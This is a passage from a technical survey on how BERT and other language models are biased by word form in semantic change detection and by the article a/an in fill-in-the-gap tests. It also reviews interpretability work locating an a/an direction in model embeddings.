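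The choice also affects the change score. Clustering by sense gives a distance of 1, because the two periods share no sense. Clustering by form gives only 0.22, because the only difference in form is that the share of plurals rises from a quarter to a half. Clustering by form can also make a word's meaning look as if it has changed when the word has only become more common in the plural.

If one plural use of "aircraft" is in the singular cluster, the index of agreement with word form drops from 1 to 0.60, and if two are, it drops to 0.30. A value of 0.4 is therefore a strong match.

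### What BERT's clusters match

Laicher and colleagues obtained the annotated sentences behind the competition data, with their original spelling and endings. They ran the English and German sentences through the smaller BERT and grouped the results with agglomerative clustering, which starts with each use in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters that lose the least information when combined. They used the silhouette score to choose the number of clusters, from 2 to 10.

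They compared the clusters with the senses assigned by humans and with four other groupings. The first, word form, groups uses in which the target word is spelled exactly the same. The second, sentence position, groups uses by whether the target is among the first three words of the sentence, the last three or the rest. The third groups them by the number of proper names in the sentence (none, one or more), and the fourth by the period the text comes from.

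Each of the four comparisons has two baselines. One uses random clusters and always gives an index close to 0. The other uses human sense labels in place of BERT's clusters, because form and meaning can be related. For example, if one sense of a word occurred only in the plural, clusters that separated the senses well would also match word form.

| Compared with | English, layer 1 | English, layer 12 | English, human senses | German, layer 1 | German, layer 12 | German, human senses |
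|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human senses | 0.022 | 0.116 | – | 0.033 | 0.119 | – |
| Word form | 0.907 | 0.389 | 0.017 | 0.706 | 0.439 | 0.036 |
| Period | 0.019 | 0.078 | 0.018 | 0.074 | 0.110 | 0.083 |
| Sentence position | 0.001 | 0.012 | −0.002 | 0.005 | −0.002 | 0.005 |
| Proper names | −0.007 | 0.025 | 0.019 | – | – | – |

In English, the layer 1 clusters are almost the same as groups based on spelling alone. At layer 12, the clusters match word form less closely, but the match is still more than three times as strong as their match with the senses human annotators assigned. Those senses hardly match word form, so a real link between form and meaning can't explain why the clusters do.

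The last layer unsurprisingly still encodes the form, since BERT was trained to predict the exact token, and *plane* and *planes* are different tokens.

The German value for layer 1 probably understates the influence of spelling on the clusters. Older German texts spell *Ackergerät* ("farm equipment") as *Ackergeräth*, and Laicher and colleagues saw that the clusters separated the two spellings. Each spelling also takes several endings, as in *Ackergeräthe* and *Ackergeräthes*. A cluster of all the *th* forms is based on spelling, but it doesn't fully match a grouping by exact form.

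### Replacing only the target word

As a remedy, Laicher and colleagues tried replacing the target word with its dictionary form before running BERT, so that "these planes were late" becomes "these plane were late". They left the other words alone because BERT learned from ordinary text. For comparison, they also converted every word in the sentence. The table shows the results for layer 12.

| | Original text | Target replaced | All words replaced |
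|---|---|---|---|
| English, index with word form | 0.389 | 0.077 | 0.018 |
| English, index with human senses | 0.116 | 0.158 | 0.111 |
| English, correlation with human change scores | 0.205 | 0.168 | 0.154 |
| German, index with word form | 0.439 | 0.150 | 0.056 |
| German, index with human senses | 0.119 | 0.161 | 0.159 |
| German, correlation with human change scores | 0.123 | 0.624 | 0.427 |

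Replacing the target word removes most of the clusters' match with word form. The rest probably comes from neighbouring words that agree with the target, such as *these* and *were*, since it nearly disappears when those words change too. More of the match remains in German, whose articles and adjectives vary with gender, number and case.

The German correlation rises from 0.123 to 0.624, while the English one falls slightly. The English correlation also falls with the average of layers 9 to 12, from 0.325 to 0.293. This drop is well within the standard error of about 0.16 for a correlation based on 40 words, but there is no sign of an improvement like the one in German.

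Laicher and colleagues conclude that spelling information is largely responsible for BERT's low performance. But spelling can't fully explain the competition results, because the organisers had already converted the text, apart from some Swedish words, to dictionary forms for copyright reasons. BERT's unfamiliarity with text in this form may have mattered more in the competition.

### Why German improves and English does not

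The clusters improve equally in English and German, with the index with the human senses rising by 0.042 in each. The difference between the languages must therefore lie in how the clusters affect the change scores.

One likely reason is that German spelling changed between the two periods. A cluster of uses with *th* contains mostly older text, so its share falls sharply in the later period and the word seems to have lost a sense. English singulars and plurals occur in both periods. Splitting them into separate clusters makes the clusters less useful, but it creates a false change only if the share of plurals shifts. German also has more word forms that clusters can track, partly because 14 of its 48 targets are verbs, compared with 4 of 37 in English.

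Another possible reason is that the English clusters still separate old uses from new ones with the same meaning, even after the target is replaced. The index between clusters and period is then 0.082 in English, more than four times the 0.018 for the human senses. In German it is 0.096, close to the 0.083 for the human senses.

Topic and style can both make a word's meaning seem to have changed more than it did. In *Capturing Evolution in Word Usage* (Martinc, Montariol and colleagues, 2020), one system ranked *neutron* as the ninth most changed of about 100 English words between the 1960s and the 1990s, although human judges ranked it 81st. Changing the spelling of *neutron* would not have corrected this, because one cluster contained only 1990s sentences about neutron stars and another contained only 1960s sentences, many in a solemn style about great scientific discoveries.

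The size of the German improvement should also be treated with some caution, because scores from clusters are unstable. When Vani K and colleagues kept their clusters but changed the formula for comparing the proportions, their German correlation rose from 0.176 to 0.525.

### Change scores without clusters

Methods that skip clustering show a similar difference between the languages. Average pairwise distance compares every use from one period with every use from the other:

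APD = (1 / (n₁ n₂)) Σ_i Σ_j (1 − cos(a_i, b_j))

Here a_i and b_j are the vectors from the two periods, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of uses. A simpler method averages the vectors for each period and takes the cosine distance between the two averages. Laicher and colleagues tested both methods, using equal-sized samples for the first. The table shows correlations with the human change scores.

| Method and layers | Text | English | German | Swedish |
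|---|---|---|---|---|
| APD, layers 1 and 12 | Original | 0.455 | 0.316 | 0.280 |
| | Target replaced | 0.455 | 0.731 | 0.602 |
| APD, layers 9 to 12 | Original | 0.571 | 0.407 | 0.554 |
| | Target replaced | 0.547 | 0.516 | 0.531 |
| Average vectors, layer 12 | Original | 0.339 | 0.472 | 0.134 |
| | Target replaced | 0.331 | 0.755 | 0.285 |

Replacing the target helps most when layer 1 is included, since that layer contains the most information about spelling. With layers 1 and 12, the replacement lowers the correlation between the English APD scores and word form from 0.613 to −0.026. The scores' correlation with the human scores stays at 0.455, so removing the bias is not enough to improve the English ranking. With layers 9 to 12, the English scores hardly depend on word form even in the original text (correlation 0.068).

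A method can score well on this benchmark without detecting change. In Swedish, Laicher and colleagues got correlations of 0.550 and 0.562 by measuring how varied each word's uses were within a single period. This works because the words that changed most also tend to have more senses. APD benefits from the same pattern, which may explain part of its lead over average vectors in Swedish.

### Word form in later studies

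Word form still affected plain BERT in 2024. Yavas and colleagues, whose clusters for *area* split into singular and plural, trained a small network to remove grammatical information from BERT's vectors. It learned to alter each vector so that a second network could not recover the word's grammatical tag, which includes number and tense, but a third could still recover the word. For *area*, the index of agreement between clusters and senses rose from 0.03 to 0.49.

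Few words improved that much. Across all nouns and verbs, the average index rose from 0.210 to 0.232. Yavas and colleagues found that in 80 of 540 words, the clusters followed number or tense although the senses did not. The average index for these words rose only from 0.04 to 0.09, so number and tense were not the only problem. For 11 words, form helped tell the senses apart, and removing it lowered the index only from 0.66 to 0.65.

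Removing information about a word's role in the sentence was riskier. It lowered the index for *field* from 0.62 to 0.26, because *field* nearly always comes before another noun when it means practical work outside an office or laboratory, as in *field techniques*. In an earlier study, *Assessing the Significance of Encoded Information in Contextualized Representations* (Yavas, 2024), features unrelated to sense determined which vectors were similar even when the sentences gave clear clues to the sense.

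### Models trained to compare uses

The biggest improvement since 2021 has come from training models on pairs of sentences that share a word, labeled by whether the word means the same thing in both. XL-LEXEME, the best known of these models, is based on XLM-RoBERTa. Periti and Tahmasebi (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison of Contextualized Word Embeddings for Lexical Semantic Change*, compared it with untuned models under the same conditions.

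| | English | German | Swedish | Average, all benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, APD | 0.563 | 0.271 | 0.270 | 0.449 |
| XL-LEXEME, APD | 0.886 | 0.839 | 0.812 | 0.751 |
| BERT, average vectors | 0.457 | 0.422 | 0.158 | 0.406 |
| XL-LEXEME, average vectors | 0.676 | 0.824 | 0.696 | 0.693 |

This training should weaken the influence of word form. The model has to give *plane* and *planes* similar vectors when both refer to aircraft, but its vectors for *plane* should differ when the word refers to an aircraft in one sentence and a surface in another.

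The German results suggest that spelling accounts for much of the gap. With average vectors, Laicher and colleagues reached 0.755 just by replacing the target, not far below XL-LEXEME's 0.824. In English, where the replacement didn't help, XL-LEXEME does much better than BERT, so its training must correct something other than word form. The setups differ somewhat, and correlations alone can't show how closely XL-LEXEME's vectors still follow spelling. Computing the index between its clusters and word form would measure that directly.

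*CALE* (2025) extends this training to pairs of different words, so the model can't rely on shared spelling to recognise when two words express the same concept. When training starts from XL-LEXEME, the resulting model matches or slightly outperforms the original in five of six languages. *LANE* (2025) addresses the opposite problem, in which a vector reflects the whole sentence too much and the target word too little. It trains the model to give the same sentence different vectors when different words are marked as the target. This improves change detection, but it doesn't specifically discourage the model from using the target's spelling.

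Training on pairs helps less with finding senses. Mosolova and colleagues clustered vectors from several models and scored how pure and complete the clusters were, with 100 as a perfect score. The larger BERT scored 71.1, and a version trained on Wiktionary examples to compare uses scored 71.8. Putting all uses of each word in a single cluster scored higher than both, at 73.6. The best method, which also took the number of senses from Wiktionary, scored 75.7. GPT-4o, asked to sort the uses directly, scored 66.9.

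Change detection can avoid this difficulty by skipping the clusters. Periti and Tahmasebi found that APD and average vectors did better than the two clustering methods they tested. But a score computed without clusters doesn't show which sense appeared or disappeared.

### Change detection in 2026

Untuned models still perform much worse than the fine-tuned XL-LEXEME. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection*, compared models across seven languages, including mmBERT, one of the updated masked models. With APD or average vectors, untuned multilingual models had an average correlation of about 0.35, compared with about 0.64 for XL-LEXEME.

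They also propose a new measure, average minimum distance, which compares each use only with the most similar use from the other period. This raised the untuned multilingual models to about 0.40. It might also reduce the effect of word form, because it can compare a plural from one period with a plural from the other. It wouldn't help with *Ackergeräth* if the later text has no uses with the old spelling. Goworek and Dubossarsky did not test either case.

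Other recent methods avoid neural vectors. *Transparent Semantic Change Detection with Dependency-Based Profiles* (Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues, 2026) tracks which words a target word is grammatically connected to. *ReFRAME or Remain* (2026) tracks the kinds of situation that a word helps describe. Both methods outperform several vector-based models. A researcher can also see which connections or situations changed and judge whether they relate to meaning.

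Converting words to dictionary forms also depends on clean text, and the competition's text has many errors. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues, 2026) checked 100 lines per period in each language for scanning errors, such as *Pro2ent* for *Prozent* ("percent"). It found 2 in the older German text and 68 in the newer, and 212 in the older Swedish text and 90 in the newer. A program that doesn't recognise *Pro2ent* can't convert it to the right form, so the misspelling remains as a clue to the period.

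Replacing a target word with its dictionary form can also introduce errors. In the English data, "without landing" became "without land", with *land* labelled as a noun, so a verb about ships reaching shore counts as a use of the noun for ground. Phan-Tat and colleagues found many such cases for the target word *land*. After the replacement, only the rest of the sentence can distinguish these uses from real uses of the noun.

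## Questions about what things are, asked with a, with an and with both

Researchers also use gaps to test what a model has learned about the world. If BERT puts *bird* in "A robin is a ___", that is some evidence it has learned what kind of thing a robin is. The researcher has to write the article in these tests, whereas in the substitution and clustering experiments it came with the text. The choice between *a* and *an* can hint at the right answer or rule it out.

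### A hammer with two articles, and with *not*

Ettinger's tests of BERT include a set of such questions, with sentences from a 1983 study by Fischler and colleagues. The set has 18 nouns, two from each of nine categories such as birds, tools and insects. Ettinger asked about each noun with and without *not*. Some questions needed *an*, because *insect* was one of the false answers. These are the larger BERT's five most probable words for *hammer*:

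| Rank | "is a ___" | "is an ___" | "is not a ___" | "is not an ___" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hammer | object | hammer | object |
| 2 | tool | instrument | weapon | instrument |
| 3 | weapon | axe | tool | axe |
| 4 | nail | implement | gun | animal |
| 5 | device | explosive | rock | artifact |

Changing *a* to *an* replaces all five predicted words, although the meaning of the question stays the same. Adding *not* reverses the meaning, but the same three words stay at the top. Most predictions agreed with the article, though Ettinger found a few exceptions, such as "An ant is not a ant".

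Without *not* in the sentence, both sizes of BERT gave the true category more probability than a false one for all 18 nouns, such as *bird* over *tree* for *robin*. Adding *not* made the true category the wrong answer, but both models still gave it more probability than the false one for all 18 nouns.

Ettinger's explanation is that training rewards a model for using the most reliable cues, and negation often doesn't lead to a clear prediction. *An* rules out most of the vocabulary, while "A robin is not a" rules out very little. Writers also tend to deny things that a reader might otherwise believe, as in "A tomato is not a vegetable". Related words therefore stay fairly likely after *not*, and a good predictor should rank some of them highly. But *robin* is still wrong as the top answer to "A robin is not a ___".

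People briefly show a similar effect. Fischler and colleagues measured the N400, a brain response that occurs about 400 milliseconds after a word and is weaker when the word is expected. After "A robin is not a", the N400 was weaker for *bird* than for *tree*, even though readers with time to think know that "A robin is not a bird" is false.

BERT did better on negative sentences that people might naturally say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___". Ettinger tried eight of these and eight less natural ones. The larger BERT preferred the true word in all the natural sentences and in none of the others. Ettinger suspects that statements like the natural ones are more frequent in the training text.

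### How much 18 nouns can show

Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023), in *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*, calculated that the original set had only a 1% chance of detecting a difference between the two best models they tested. They built two larger sets, one by filling a template with nouns and categories from older studies, and the other by having GPT-3 write sentences, which they cleaned by hand. The table gives percentages for the larger BERT.

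| | Original, 18 pairs | Template, 770 pairs | GPT-3, 750 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected category in the top five, without *not* | 100 | 65.1 | 53.8 |
| Top word changes with *not* | 33.3 | 53.5 | 40.3 |

BERT is therefore worse at categorizing nouns, and more sensitive to *not*, than the 18-noun test suggested. Shivagunde and colleagues conclude that the test's small size may have skewed earlier findings.

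But a changed answer isn't always better. When *not* is added to Ettinger's sentence about a robin, the top prediction changes from *bird* to *robin*. This counts as a response to negation, even though it is false that a robin is not a robin.

The article can also change when *not* is added, because the template uses a different category in the second sentence, as in "A robin is a bird" and "A robin is not a tree". If the categories are *tool* and *insect*, the questions become "A hammer is a ___" and "A hammer is not an ___". BERT's top word then changes from *hammer* to *object* because of the article. Shivagunde and colleagues don't report how many pairs switch articles. In the original set of 18 pairs, four would switch if each category served equally often as the false one, and the top word changed in only six pairs. A cleaner test would keep the article the same and add only *not*.

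Much newer models still often mishandle negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?", then asked them again with *not* added. When the first answer was right, the models repeated it for the negated question in 37.4 to 71.1 percent of cases. The rate was 52.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna and 39.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. Models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it. When they changed the answer, the new one was nearly always in the right category, such as another city instead of *Madrid*.

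These models answer whole questions instead of filling a gap, so their rates aren't comparable with BERT's. But the weakness isn't limited to small masked models. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) also reports much lower accuracy on negated prompts, although it finds that *not* does change the models' internal scores.

### When the article gives away the answer

Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020), in *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, tested whether BERT gives the same answer when a question is plural instead of singular. They collected 576 nouns from WordNet in Ettinger's nine categories and asked about each in the singular ("A robin is a ___") and the plural ("Robins are ___"). They compared the probabilities of only the nine category words and counted an answer as correct if the right word had the highest probability.

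| | Singular | Plural | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 67.5% | 44.1% | 36.6% |
| BERT, noun and gap only | 30.6% | 39.8% | 20.7% |
| word2vec | 60.6% | 54.7% | 43.8% |

BERT's accuracy falls from 0.68 to 0.44 when the questions are plural. For example, it ranks *vehicle* first for "A car is a ___" but *trees* first for "Cars are ___". Word2vec does better than BERT on plurals. This older method gives each word one fixed vector, and here it picks the category whose vector is closest to the noun's.

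Ravichander and colleagues conclude that a high score on such a test doesn't show that BERT has a general grasp of categories, because a model with that grasp should pass both versions. They also warn that a well-chosen sentence pattern can supply part of the answer. BERT was right 78.3 percent of the time when Wikipedia contained the noun and its category in the exact pattern "[noun] is a [category]", so it may partly be recalling phrases it has seen. They recommend adding consistency checks and controls to these tests.

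The article is one clue to the answer in a singular question. *Insect* is the only one of the nine categories that starts with a vowel sound, and Cao, Yamada and colleagues point out in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* that Ravichander and colleagues always chose the article that fits the right answer. "A bumblebee is an ___" therefore has only one grammatical answer among the nine, and a model could get it right without having learned anything about bumblebees. BERT ranks *birds* above *insects* in "Bumblebees are ___", which has no article.

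The published figures show that this can't explain the whole drop. BERT got 389 nouns right in the singular and 254 in the plural, a difference of 135. The largest category has 132 nouns, so even if it were the insects, and BERT got every one right in the singular and wrong in the plural, three nouns would be left unexplained. The true share is probably much smaller. When Ravichander and colleagues put Ettinger's 18 nouns into the plural, BERT got four wrong, and at most two of those can be insects.

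So plural questions must also be harder for another reason. BERT does better with plurals than with singulars when it sees only the noun and a gap, so the nouns themselves don't seem to be the problem. But adding "A ... is a" raises the singular score by 37 points, while adding "are" raises the plural score by only 4. One likely reason is that *a* signals a noun, while "Cars are" often continues with an adjective such as *expensive*. Separate scores for insects would show how much the sound of the answer also matters.

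### Wordings that avoid the choice

Using *a* in every question creates the opposite problem, because it lowers the probability of correct answers that start with a vowel. Hanna and Mareček (2021), in *Analyzing BERT’s Knowledge of Hypernymy via Prompting*, did this for 863 nouns in 25 categories and found that BERT failed to produce *animal* and *instrument*. They couldn't use plurals instead because BERT's tokeniser splits many plural category words into several pieces, which don't fit in a single gap.

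They tried several other wordings. In the table, "expected" is how often BERT's first answer was the category listed in the data, and "valid" also counts any broader term for the noun in WordNet.

| Wording | Expected | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| A robin is a ___ | 30.3% | 36.2% |
| A robin is a type of ___ | 16.2% | 21.7% |
| My favorite ___ is a robin | 35.7% | 50.8% |
| a ___, such as a robin | 48.3% | 54.9% |
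| Average of three wordings | 29.8% | 38.6% |

"A type of" gives no clue to the answer's first sound, but it nearly halves the score, probably because the phrase is less common in the training text. The best wording still has *a* right before the gap. Removing the cue therefore doesn't guarantee a better test, because rewording the question changes much else too.

The last row averages BERT's predictions after *a*, *an* and "a type of", with equal weights. Averaging hardly changes the first column but slightly raises the second. Excluding answers that only repeat the noun, as in "A daisy is a daisy", the share of valid answers rises from 46.6 to 53.0 percent. Hanna and Mareček explain that averaging brings up words such as *animal*, which are often true but aren't the category listed in the data. This result comes closest to measuring the effect of asking with both articles, though "a type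 of" may account for some of the gain.

### Mixing the two sets of answers

Cao and colleagues also ask each question with *a* and with *an*, but they weight the two sets of probabilities by the relative frequencies of *a* and *an* in the Corpus of Contemporary American English, a large collection of texts.

With the right weights, this removes the article's influence completely. Let c be the rest of the sentence, which has an indefinite article of unknown form before the gap. The article must be one or the other, so the probability of a word w is

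P(w | c) = P(an | c) × P(w | an, c) + P(a | c) × P(w | a, c)

The weights are the probabilities of *an* and *a* in this context. In the invented price example, *an* has a probability of 0.206, the sum of the five products, and *a* has a probability of 0.794. For *rise*, the mixture is 0.206 × 0.0194 + 0.794 × 0.4987 = 0.40, which is its probability without the article.

A corpus-wide weight is the same for every sentence, so it will usually be somewhat wrong. The table compares the results, assuming that *an* makes up 15 percent of indefinite articles in the corpus. The last column uses equal weights.

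| Word | Exact weights | Corpus weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| rise | 0.40 | 0.427 | 0.259 |
| boost | 0.25 | 0.267 | 0.162 |
| hike | 0.15 | 0.160 | 0.097 |
| upsurge | 0.12 | 0.088 | 0.289 |
| improvement | 0.08 | 0.059 | 0.193 |

The corpus weights come close, and they do far better than *an* alone, which gave *rise* a probability of 0.02. Equal weights do much worse than the corpus weights and rank *upsurge* first.

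Bayes' rule gives the size of the error. Write p for the probability of *an* in this context and q for the weight used in its place. Replacing P(w | an, c) with P(w | c) × P(an | w, c) / p, and doing the same for *a*, gives

mixture(w) = P(w | c) × [ (q / p) × P(an | w, c) + ((1 − q) / (1 − p)) × P(a | w, c) ]

If q equals p, the bracket is 1 for every word. Otherwise, it is roughly q/p for words that start with a vowel sound and roughly (1 − q)/(1 − p) for the rest. Here these factors are 0.73 and 1.07, which changes the balance between the two groups but not the order of words within each.

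The error can put a wrong answer first when the right answer starts with a vowel. Suppose a model gives *insect* a probability of 0.80 after "A moth is an" and *bird* a probability of 0.20 after "A moth is a". With corpus weights of 0.15 for *an* and 0.85 for *a*, *insect* gets 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12 and *bird* gets 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.17, so *bird* ranks first. If the probability of *an* in that sentence were actually 0.6, the exact mixture would be 0.48 for *insect* and 0.08 for *bird*.

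A researcher could get better weights from the model itself. Cao and colleagues also tested two Llama models, which predict text from left to right. After "A moth is", such a model gives probabilities for *a* and *an*, which can be scaled to add up to 1 and used as the formula's weights. With BERT, one could hide the article as well as the noun, but the result would still be approximate because BERT's training doesn't guarantee that its predictions for the two gaps are consistent with each other, as the formula requires.

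Cao and colleagues report results only for the mixture, so the effect of the remedy on their scores is unknown. They made the comparison with people fairer by telling human participants that answers could start with a vowel or a consonant. The models did best on opposites, where the top model's first answer was correct 57 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for people. For most of the other five word relations, the best model gave a correct first answer less than half as often as people did. The fixed weights may have made the models miss some answers that start with a vowel, but there are too few of these to explain so large a gap.

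### Swapping the article in text simplification

Wada and colleagues' 2023 system for replacing difficult words with easier ones uses both articles to find candidates rather than to test a model's knowledge. It collects 300 sentences that contain the difficult word, sorts them into four clusters and replaces the word with a gap. T5, a model that can fill a gap with one or more tokens, then generates 20 suggestions for each sentence. If the gap comes right after *a* or *an*, the system switches the article and generates another 20. It drops suggestions of more than one word and counts how often the others occur in each cluster. It gives more weight to clusters whose suggestions overlap more with a separate list of similar words.

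Switching the article lets *deal* and *treaty* appear as suggestions for *accord*. But T5 generates 20 suggestions for each article however likely that article is, which is closer to weighting the two articles equally than to weighting them by their exact probabilities. This matters less here than in a test of knowledge, which often scores only the first answer. Some unsuitable candidates are acceptable in a simplification system because it ranks them again later. Sentences with *a* or *an* before the gap also contribute up to twice as many suggestions as other sentences, so they influence the counts more.

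The later ranking can bring back the article's influence. For English, the system combines four rankings with weights of 5, 1, 1 and 1. The first compares the contextual embeddings of the candidate and the original word, and the second uses the candidate's probability in the gap. Both use the sentence to be simplified, and Wada and colleagues describe switching the article only when generating suggestions. If that sentence contains "an accord", *deal* can therefore rank lower in both, though it stays on the list.

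On Swords, this system reaches a strict F score of 41.8 on conceivable words, compared with 39.9 for the 2022 similarity method. But Wada and colleagues changed several things at once and tested only the clustering separately, so their results don't show how much the swap contributes.

### When other words agree too

Wada and colleagues switch the article only in English, although they also built Spanish and Portuguese versions of the system. They note that annotators in both languages suggest masculine and feminine nouns for the same target, so a fixed gender would exclude good answers there too.

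In Italian, a question would need more than two versions. A hammer can be *uno strumento* ("an instrument"), *un attrezzo* ("a tool"), *un'arma* ("a weapon") or *una cosa* ("a thing"), and each answer takes a different form of the article.

Adjectives make this even harder. "A sudden increase" can be *un improvviso aumento* or *un'improvvisa crescita*. Hiding the noun and changing only the article leaves *improvviso* masculine, so the sentence contains conflicting cues. The mixing formula still works, but each term needs a complete version of the sentence with every agreeing word changed, and the weights become the probabilities of those versions.

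The program that Amini and colleagues wrote for Spanish makes such changes, but only for nouns that refer to people or animals. If a gap replaced the noun, this restriction would disappear, but the program would still have to find every word that agrees with the missing noun.

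## How language models represent the a/an rule

The remedies so far change the text around the gap. Removing the article's influence inside a model would require finding how the model represents the difference between words that follow *a* and words that follow *an*. Kim and Lee found that, in models that generate text from left to right, this difference lies along a single direction in the word vectors, and that the models use this direction to predict the article before they generate the noun. When BERT fills a gap after *an*, it instead starts from the article and predicts the noun.

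### One direction for the first sound

A model receives *hour* as a single token that doesn't contain the word's letters or sounds. Kim and Lee cite earlier studies that recovered much of a word's spelling from its vector, but a model that relied on spelling alone would put *a* before *hour* and *an* before *university*. Kim and Lee's first experiment therefore separates sound from spelling.

They scanned up to 500,000 English Wikipedia articles and recorded which tokens came directly after *a* or *an*. They kept tokens that occurred there at least 30 times and followed the same form at least 95 percent of the time. They labeled tokens that followed *an* as vowel-initial, whatever their first letter. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to tell the two groups apart from their vectors. They trained it on regular words such as *apple* and *banana* and tested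 it on exceptions such as *hour*, *honor*, *one* and *unique*, which a rule based on the first letter would get wrong.

The table shows the results for three models. The sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Qwen 2.5 (3B) | Gemma 3 (1B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions classified correctly | 41 of 41 | 39 of 41 | 49 of 50 |
| Accuracy on unseen regular words | 99.89% | 99.85% | 99.93% |
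| The same, after removing the direction | 40.82% | 38.31% | 51.74% |
| The same, with shuffled labels | 61.2% | 59.4% | 56.9% |

The classifier got *heir* and *honors* wrong for Qwen, and the word piece *hei* for Gemma.

The classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, form a direction d. The dot product E_w · d measures how far word w lies towards the vowel-initial end. To check whether the rest of the vector contains the same information, Kim and Lee subtracted this component from every word,

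E′_w = E_w − (E_w · d) d

and trained a new classifier on what remained. It did worse than classifiers that learned from randomly shuffled labels. A small neural network, which can find curved boundaries, scored between 49 and 54 percent on the exceptions when both groups counted equally, which is about what guessing would give. The difference between the two kinds of word therefore seems to lie almost entirely along this one direction.

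The labels come from written articles rather than a pronouncing dictionary, so the direction separates words that take *an* from words that take *a*. In English this is nearly the same as separating words that begin with vowel sounds from words that begin with consonant sounds, but a model could learn the distinction without learning anything else about pronunciation.

The softmax formula suggests how training could produce such a direction. Suppose *hour* is the right answer in context c, just after *an*, and h is the model's final vector there. One training step then changes the output vectors as follows:

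change in E_hour ∝ (1 − P(hour | c)) h

change in E_w ∝ −P(w | c) h, for every other word w

The vectors for *hour*, *apple* and *idea* move towards h when these words follow *an*. The words have little in common as topics, so their vectors all accumulate the part of h that contexts ending in *an* share. This does not depend on spelling. The three models use the same vector for a word as input and as output, so the component is also available when the word appears in a prompt.

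### Invented words

A direction in the vectors doesn't necessarily affect what a model writes. A model could also get "an hour" right just because the phrase is common in its training text. Kim and Lee addressed both points with a version of the wug test, which comes from a 1958 study where speakers added endings to made-up words such as *wug*.

They drew 500 random vectors with the same average and spread as those of real words. They removed each vector's component along d, which leaves z̃, and added back a chosen amount α:

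z(α) = z̃ + α d

Each result works as an invented word that has no spelling and never occurred in training. The invented words are not near-copies of real ones, since their average cosine similarity to the closest real word was between 0.17 and 0.24, compared with about 0.7 between a real word and its closest neighbour.

Kim and Lee put each invented word into a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ___", asked the model to translate it, and started its answer with "I saw". The Chinese sentence contains no cue for *a* or *an*, so the model's choice between them has to depend on the invented word.

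The models' first choice was *a* for almost all the invented words when α matched the average for real consonant-initial words, and *an* for most of them when it matched the average for vowel-initial words. Only α had changed, so the models must be applying a general pattern and not just repeating familiar phrases. They preferred *a* at the consonant-initial average more strongly than *an* at the vowel-initial average, which Kim and Lee link to *a* being much more common in English.

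### Forecasting the noun

In the translation test, the invented word was already in the prompt, but a left-to-right model usually has to write the article before the noun appears. Kim and Lee therefore tested whether the vector that the model uses to predict the article already contains a prediction of the word after it.

They used FutureLens, a 2023 method that learns to estimate a model's next final vector from its current one. If h_t is the vector at the point where the model predicts the article, the estimate is

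F(h_t) = W h_t + b

For each layer, the matrix W and the vector b were adjusted until F(h_t) gave nearly the same word probabilities as the model itself gives once the article is in place. This training used 90,000 Wikipedia passages, and another 10,000 were used for testing. In the best layers, the word that followed the article in the text was among the top five predictions about 90 percent of the time. Predictions were much less accurate at randomly chosen positions.

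To change the forecast, they next ran the estimate backwards to find the direction in h_t that corresponds to d, which is Wᵀd scaled to length 1. They set the component along this direction to its average for the other article and let the model continue. In the most effective layers, this switched the model's first choice between *a* and *an* in roughly 84 to 90 percent of cases, depending on the model. The rest of the vector stayed the same, so changing the forecast's sound component is usually enough to change the article.

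These rates apply to predictable text, because Kim and Lee kept only passages where the model's first choice was right for both the article and the word after it. When the noun is hard to guess, the model's forecast of it should be less accurate, and its choice of article may depend more on how common each article is.

The method also worked in a much larger model and in two other languages where the article comes first.

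| Model | Forms | Next word in top five | Same, random positions | Form switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B), English | *a* / *an* | 81.8% | 45.1% | 86.1% |
| Lucie (7B), French | *le*, *la* / *l'* | 94.8% | 57.0% | 74.9% |
| Minerva (7B), Italian | *un* / *uno* | 91.4% | 36.9% | 66.3% |

In the 70B model, switching from *an* to *a* worked in 92.5 percent of cases and switching from *a* to *an* in 79.7 percent, which again suggests that *a* is the default.

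In Korean and Turkish, the form that varies comes after the noun, so the model can choose it without predicting a later word. Kim and Lee used only the invented-word test for these two languages. Korean marks the object of a verb with *eul* after a consonant and *reul* after a vowel. Turkish has *evde* ("at home") but *okulda* ("at school"), because the vowel in the ending must match the one before it. In both languages, and in French and Italian, moving an invented word along the direction learned for that language shifted the model's predictions towards the other form.

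The Italian result is only about sound, since *un* and *uno* are both masculine. It doesn't show how models represent gender, which affected substitution more than sound did.

### Direct questions about sound

Kim and Lee also asked the three small models directly about the invented words. They used one prompt to ask whether the noun in "the ___" begins with a vowel sound, and another to ask whether it begins with a consonant sound. Moving the word along d had only a weak and inconsistent effect on the answers, although the same change reliably switched the article.

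Language models may choose articles better than they answer questions about pronunciation because they learn the two abilities from different evidence. Every "an hour" in the training text helps a model choose articles, while answers about pronunciation depend on passages that describe how words sound, and no such passage exists for an invented word. Small models may also be bad at questions about pronunciation in general, which could be tested with real words such as *hour*. Either way, a model's answers about how a word sounds are poor evidence of how sound affects the words it chooses.

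### What leads a model to write *an*

The earlier paper *We found an neuron in GPT-2* traced the prediction of *an* to a single neuron, one of the small units that make up a layer. The experiment used a prompt about fruit trees that ends "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". GPT-2 Large gave *an* a probability of 64 percent, but ranked *a* above *an* when *lemon* replaced *apple*. Copying the neuron's value from the *apple* version into the *lemon* version restored half of the original difference between the scores of *an* and *a*.

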